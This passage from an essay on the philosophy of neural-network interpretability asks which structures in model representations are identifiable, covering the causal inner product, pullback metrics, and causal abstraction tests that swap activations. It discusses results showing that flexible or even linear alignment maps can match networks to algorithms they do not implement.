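The other tests give little independent support to this inner product. Separating French from Spanish passages requires only the product of a context vector and a token direction, which the predictions already fix. The experiment with "Long live the" uses Σ⁻¹, but moving the context vector by Σ⁻¹*u* changes the log-odds between any two words by exactly the causal inner product of *u* and the vector from one word to the other. The result therefore follows from inner products we could calculate without running the model. The best evidence specific to this geometry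 is that related concepts were less orthogonal than unrelated ones, which random directions would not explain.

### Distance as change in the output

Another way to get distances is to measure how much the output changes as we move through the layer. Suppose a network turns an internal value *z* into the output *z*². The values 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced, but their outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The pullback distance between two values adds up the changes in the output *f* along the way:

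∫ |*f*′(*z*)| d*z*

This gives 3 for the first interval and 5 for the second. A second network might store *w* = *z*² internally and output *w* unchanged. Its internal values are 1, 4 and 9, and its pullback distances are again 3 and 5. Relabelling the internal values changes the size of each step and the slope of *f* by factors that cancel.

With more dimensions, the pullback distance is the length of the shortest path through the network's possible outputs. If those outputs form a semicircle of radius 1, the pullback distance between its ends is π, although the straight line between them has length 2.

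Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, apply this to models that generate data, such as images, from a smaller set of internal coordinates. These coordinates are far less constrained than a language model's context vectors, because any smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse can leave the distribution of generated data unchanged. Syrota and colleagues prove that pullback distances, angles and volumes are still the same in all equivalent models. They assume, among other things, that the generator is smooth and never produces the same output from two internal points. Ordinary distances are the same only if the outputs form a flat surface.

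A distance can be identifiable without being informative. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between any two distinct points. Relabelling never changes this distance, but we can learn only the number of distinct points from it, as in Newman's objection.

Experiments testing the method compared distances between the same 100 pairs of images across 30 models trained from different seeds. Relative to their average, pullback distances varied less across models than ordinary distances did, for both handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The generator for faces didn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so the method may work more widely than the proof guarantees. But some of the variation in ordinary distances could come from differences in overall scale, which many researchers would ignore.

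This method requires a measure of distance between outputs. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice affects the result, but argue that most data come with units of measurement that make it easier. For a language model, we could use the KL divergence between predictions. For a small change δ in the context vector, this is approximately

½ δᵀΣₓδ

where Σₓ is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token after text *x*. The causal inner product also gives a squared length for the same change, which is δᵀΣδ. Apart from the factor of ½, the two formulas differ only in how they weight tokens. One uses the model's current predictions, and the other counts every token equally. When the model is almost certain of the next token, Σₓ is close to zero and moving the context vector slightly makes almost no difference to the output, but the causal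 length of the move stays the same.

Both metrics depend on how we choose to weight the tokens or compare the outputs, and the model's predictions don't determine that choice. Once we have chosen, the distances are facts about the model that no relabelling can change. Whether two steps between tokens are parallel doesn't depend on any weighting, so a realist has a better reason to believe in parallelism than in either metric.

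A realist could object that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its ordinary distances are facts too. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that these facts are about the weights and the training that produced them. To generalise from one training run, researchers would have to show that the distances are stable across runs, as Kornblith and colleagues partly did for image classifiers.

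### Inner layers

The symmetry of the last layer also appears inside a Transformer. Attention uses the inner product of a query vector and a key vector to determine how much one token's processing draws on another. Yao and colleagues point out that we can transform the keys by any invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose without changing this inner product. The transformation can change the angles between keys. For instance, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling their second coordinates changes the cosine of the angle between them to −0.8.

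KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them, so two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Many recent models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, which rules out some transformations but still allows uneven stretches.

The same change to queries and keys does not affect the residual stream. Many language models scale the residual stream's vector to a fixed length before passing it to each layer. Once we fold any learned factors for individual neurons into the surrounding weights, those weights can compensate if we rotate the stream or multiply it by a positive number. They can't generally compensate for an uneven stretch, because it changes the vectors' relative lengths before the scaling. By the same principle, then, we should ignore uneven stretches among the keys but count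 them in the residual stream. A realist who follows this principle must choose a group of transformations for each place in the network.

These symmetries are changes a network can undo, but two networks with the same predictions may also differ in other ways. For example, they might reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of inner layers as an open problem, and Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about earlier layers applies only to networks without redundant neurons, so for most networks, equal predictions don't yet tell us what the inner layers have in common.

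## Interventions as the privileged structure

An experimenter can study a network's intermediate steps by intervening on a layer's activations. A realist might therefore propose that a representation's real structure is causal, and consists in which changes to activations produce which changes in output.

### Relations between causal properties

Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, gives this proposal a philosophical basis by distinguishing abstract from concrete structure. Abstract structure is the pattern that a relation forms, whatever it relates. Concrete structure also includes which properties are related and what the relation is. A blueprint and the house built from it share only abstract structure. Newman's method of listing pairs can reproduce any abstract structure of the right size, but it can't reproduce a concrete one, because the listed pairs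 need not involve the right properties or the right relation.

The properties that matter on this view are causal ones, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. Mass, for example, disposes a body to accelerate in a certain way when a force acts on it. Structures are the relations that such dispositions produce, so knowing a structure means knowing something about the natures of the things in it. Chakravartty therefore rejects Worrall's claim that we can know structure but not nature.

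David Papineau complained that a structuralism this generous doesn't restrict belief at all. Chakravartty replies that we should believe only in detection properties, those with a causal link to our instruments, and stay neutral about the rest. Fresnel's equations require light to have an intensity and a direction of travel, which we can detect, but they don't require an ether.

In a network, the weights determine how each activation is disposed to affect later ones, and an experimenter can observe both the cause and the effect. So a realist can believe in the complete function from a layer's activations to the network's output. But this amounts to little more than believing in the later layers' weights. Realists usually want to say something more general, such as that two networks share a mechanism or that a network implements a certain algorithm. To do so, they have to match the network's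 activations with something else, such as another network's activations or an algorithm's variables.

### Mechanisms that survive a change of environment

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) also connects structural realism with mechanisms, in an argument about how to train language models. A model trained to predict text will assign a high probability to the statement that Berlin is the capital of France if the statement appears often enough in the training text. Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds across relevant changes of environment, and that objectivity belongs to the mechanisms connecting things, not to objects, states or predictions.

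In one of the paper's examples, *X*₁ varies at random with standard deviation *e*, which differs between environments. *Y* is *X*₁ plus noise with the same standard deviation, and *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the best weights for predicting *Y* in two environments.

| Used to predict *Y* | Weights when *e* = 1 | Weights when *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 |
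| *X*₂ | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.90 |

Only the weight on *X*₁ when it is the only predictor stays the same across environments, and it describes the mechanism that produces *Y*. But using both quantities gives better predictions within each environment, reducing the mean squared error from 9 to 0.9 when *e* is 3. Training for accuracy in one environment therefore favours weights that fail in another.

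This argument leaves open which changes a mechanism has to survive. Lopez-Paz does not apply the argument to activations, but the same question arises for them. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, Lopez-Paz holds that we can't know the answer in advance and must revise our theories and our list of permitted transformations together. Lopez-Paz also concedes that invariant risk minimisation, a training method based on the idea, has had limited empirical success.

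### Testing for an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results.

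We can adapt a small network of theirs that solves this task when each object is a 0 or a 1. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃). If the first pair matches, neurons 1 and 2 are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. Neurons 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. Let *p* be the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and *q* the sum of neurons 3 and 4. The later layers compute

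|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)

and the network answers "no" if this is positive and "yes" otherwise.

We hypothesize that neurons 1 and 2 store whether the first pair matches. To test this, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations of neurons 1 and 2 with their activations on another input, the source. This is called an interchange intervention.

| Run | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | Final value | Answer |
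|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Source: pairs (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with neurons 1 and 2 from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1.98 | Yes |

We make the same swap in the algorithm. The source's first pair doesn't match, and neither does the base's second pair, so the algorithm answers "yes", as the network does. Neither input alone produces that answer, so the network can't have copied it from either. If we swap neurons 1 and 3 instead, the network answers "no" and the test fails. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

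### Learning which part to swap

In trained networks, variables seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. Suppose the horizontal neuron in our wide rectangle stores one variable and the vertical neuron another, and we rotate the layer by 45° anticlockwise. A is still at (0, 0), but B is now at (1.41, 1.41) and D at (0.71, 2.12). Giving A the first variable's value from D should produce B. Copying the first neuron's activation gives (0.71, 0) instead, which matches none of the four conditions. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, we get B.

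Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples. Let φ be the alignment map, which re-describes a layer's activations, and let *S* be a matrix that keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero. If *b* and *s* are the activations for the base and the source, the network continues from

φ⁻¹( φ(*b*) − *S*φ(*b*) + *S*φ(*s*) )

The researcher freezes the network's weights and chooses how many coordinates to swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. The researcher measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues report that this method succeeded on a network trained to compare two pairs, where no set of individual neurons had worked.

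### Any network can match any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we permit every one-to-one map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
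- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof constructs the maps layer by layer. The main idea is easiest to see in an algorithm with one intermediate variable. Since different inputs have different activations, φ can describe each activation pattern as the variable's value and a code that identifies the input. A swap combines one input's value with another input's code. If the two inputs have the same value, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct because the network solves the task.

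If the values differ, the swap produces a combination that no input produces, so we can choose which activation pattern φ⁻¹ assigns to it. Choosing one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, for every such combination, turns the map into a lookup table of correct answers. Slightly different patterns lead to the same output, so each combination can have its own. With more variables, the spare neurons carry forward the information that later steps need.

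Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They used reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps and began with the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the network's third layer, which might suggest that the network had already combined the two comparisons there. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network does each step. Even for an untrained network, accuracy exceeded 80%. But flexible maps did no better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, which shows that a map can exist without being easy to learn.

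The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stopped just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they can't solve the task, so this result is purely experimental.

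The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later. Rotations came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. The simplest map that works therefore seems to be evidence of what a network has learned, even though the mere existence of a map isn't. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing for linear maps but say they can't justify it formally.

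### Newman's objection in causal form

The theorem extends Newman's objection to algorithms. Newman could always find some relation with the required pattern, and Sutter and colleagues show that some map always matches a given algorithm to a network, provided the network's layers keep inputs distinct and have enough capacity. In both cases, the seemingly informative claim that the relation or map exists is only a claim about capacity.

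The permitted maps serve as the invariance group. Suppose a network matches an algorithm under a map φ from some group. If we apply a transformation *g* from the same group to a layer and undo it in the next layer's computation, the new network matches the algorithm under the map that first undoes *g* and then applies φ, which is also in the group. Our choice to permit rotations, invertible linear maps or all one-to-one maps therefore determines which changes to a layer make no difference to the algorithm the network carries out.

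So we still have to choose a group, although interventions provide new evidence once we have chosen one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a one-to-one re-description preserves exact agreement under interventions, but that we can't tell from this agreement where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

### When an implementation explains

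Geiger and colleagues relate the theorem to an older debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system runs a program whenever we can pair its states with the program's states, then almost any physical system runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations, including those that would hold in circumstances that never arise. The theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because it applies even when we require causal relations.

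They accept the theorem and define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. Even a gerrymandered map gives an experimenter perfect control over the network, at least in principle, and lets them change one variable without disturbing the others, but it may not give a good explanation.

For example, a circuit might store whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. We can compare these two values to work out whether the second pair matches, so a one-to-one map turns this circuit into the natural algorithm. But to make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, we have to fix the first value and also rewire the second so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit works by comparing two matches.

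Geiger and colleagues think such intuitions come from what we want explanations to do. They think that if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs, there would be nothing more to ask for. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. If a child really compares two matches, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should be able to do the task with arrows. Failure would be evidence that we had misdescribed the child's method. They cite Huang and others, who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how language models would perform on variants of a task.

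Realists have a further reason to want more than a match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that believing a network implements one particular algorithm requires evidence that singles out that algorithm, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't always single one out.

### Restricting complexity

Permitting only simple maps, the most obvious remedy, doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. The argument requires only that a layer have one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

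Suppose one neuron, with activation *g*, records the gender of a sentence's subject as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and later layers ignore it. A second neuron, with activation *n*, makes the next verb plural if *n* is positive and singular if *n* is negative. All the subjects are singular, so *n* is always −1. Let the map be the invertible linear transformation that takes (*g*, *n*) to (*g* + *n*, *g*).

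| | Gender neuron | Number neuron | Re-described | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | Singular |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | Singular |
| Base with the source's first coordinate | −1 | 1 | (0, −1) | Plural |

The swap seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although the network never uses gender for that purpose. Rotations are safer here, because they could raise the number neuron only to 0. But if the neuron had started at −0.8, a 45° rotation would have raised it to 0.2 and made the verb plural. The paper proves that rotations can also produce such false variables, though under stricter conditions than invertible linear maps require.

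Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the gender effect in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit sums. One proposed algorithm stores whether adding the units digits produces a carry. If we take that variable from 18 + 11 and put it into 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map could.

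However, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction in the swapped plane, while the output changed along a perpendicular one. When the experimenters removed the plane, and with it the supposed carry variable, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

If we limit the maps more tightly, we face earlier choices again. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If neither an invertible linear map nor its inverse can lengthen a vector, the map must be orthogonal. But length depends on an inner product, and a language model's predictions don't determine one, so Park and colleagues had to propose a causal inner product. Limiting the number of layers in a flexible map creates a different problem. Composing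 two eight-layer maps may take sixteen layers, so these maps don't form a group, and whether a network passes the test can depend on how we first described its activations.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards that apply to any kind of map: matching each of the algorithm's variables to a separate group of network variables, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these steps reduce the problem of gerrymandered maps but do not eliminate it.

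### Keeping activations in their natural range

Another proposal is to trust an intervention only if it produces activations that the network could have produced itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily swaps violate this condition. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point outside the disc, at distance √2 · *r* from its centre. They also found that three widely used intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, produced unnatural activations.

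An intervention that moves activations outside their natural range can be harmless, for instance if the next layer's weights cancel the difference. It can also activate pathways that the network never normally uses, and these may produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that kept swapped activations closer to natural ones, and this didn't reduce accuracy in a language model with seven billion parameters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that stays within the natural range by moving along the surface on which the activations lie. If they form a circle, the method follows the circle instead of cutting across it.

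This restriction has a good reason independent of triviality. A claim about how a network works concerns the states it can be in, so its behaviour in impossible states may be irrelevant. But the restriction doesn't exclude our false gender variable, because the swap produced a masculine subject with the number neuron at 1, which is the state that "the men" would produce.

Requiring interventions to stay near the natural range of activations doesn't exclude lookup tables either. In the one-variable version of the theorem, φ⁻¹ can send each new combination to a point extremely close to the natural activations of some input with the predicted output, so every swap would stay almost exactly within the natural range. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, we don't know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so it is hard to check whether distance from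 the natural range reliably identifies those that succeed for the wrong one.

### Generalisation and use

Requiring a map to work on new inputs counts against lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with different names. The map had learned facts about particular names that the algorithm doesn't use.

Of the proposed restrictions, this one has the strongest justification independent of Newman's objection, because realists already ask the same of scientific theories. A limit on complexity is harder to justify by itself. The best argument for linear maps is that they pick out information the next layer can easily read, but our false gender variable shows that the network need not use that information.

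Generalisation can't solve that problem alone. A map that connects gender to the number neuron would also work on new nouns, as long as the gender neuron responds to them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues measured the effect in Pythia-1b on examples they hadn't used for training. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents something in a task only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to perform the task. We can test for use by removing the supposed variable, as in the addition experiment, or by changing the input. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" doesn't make a competent model choose a plural verb.

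Chakravartty's account explains why use matters to a realist. In our small example, the gender neuron has no disposition to affect the verb, so the two have no causal relation that a structure could include. The map creates the connection during the swap.

Tests of generalisation and use apply to individual maps and don't select a group of them. Their results also depend on which new inputs we try, so the problem of choosing vowels comes up again. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between kinds of system and between tasks. A rotation may be enough to find the variables in one network, while another network may store its variables in a form that no linear map can separate.
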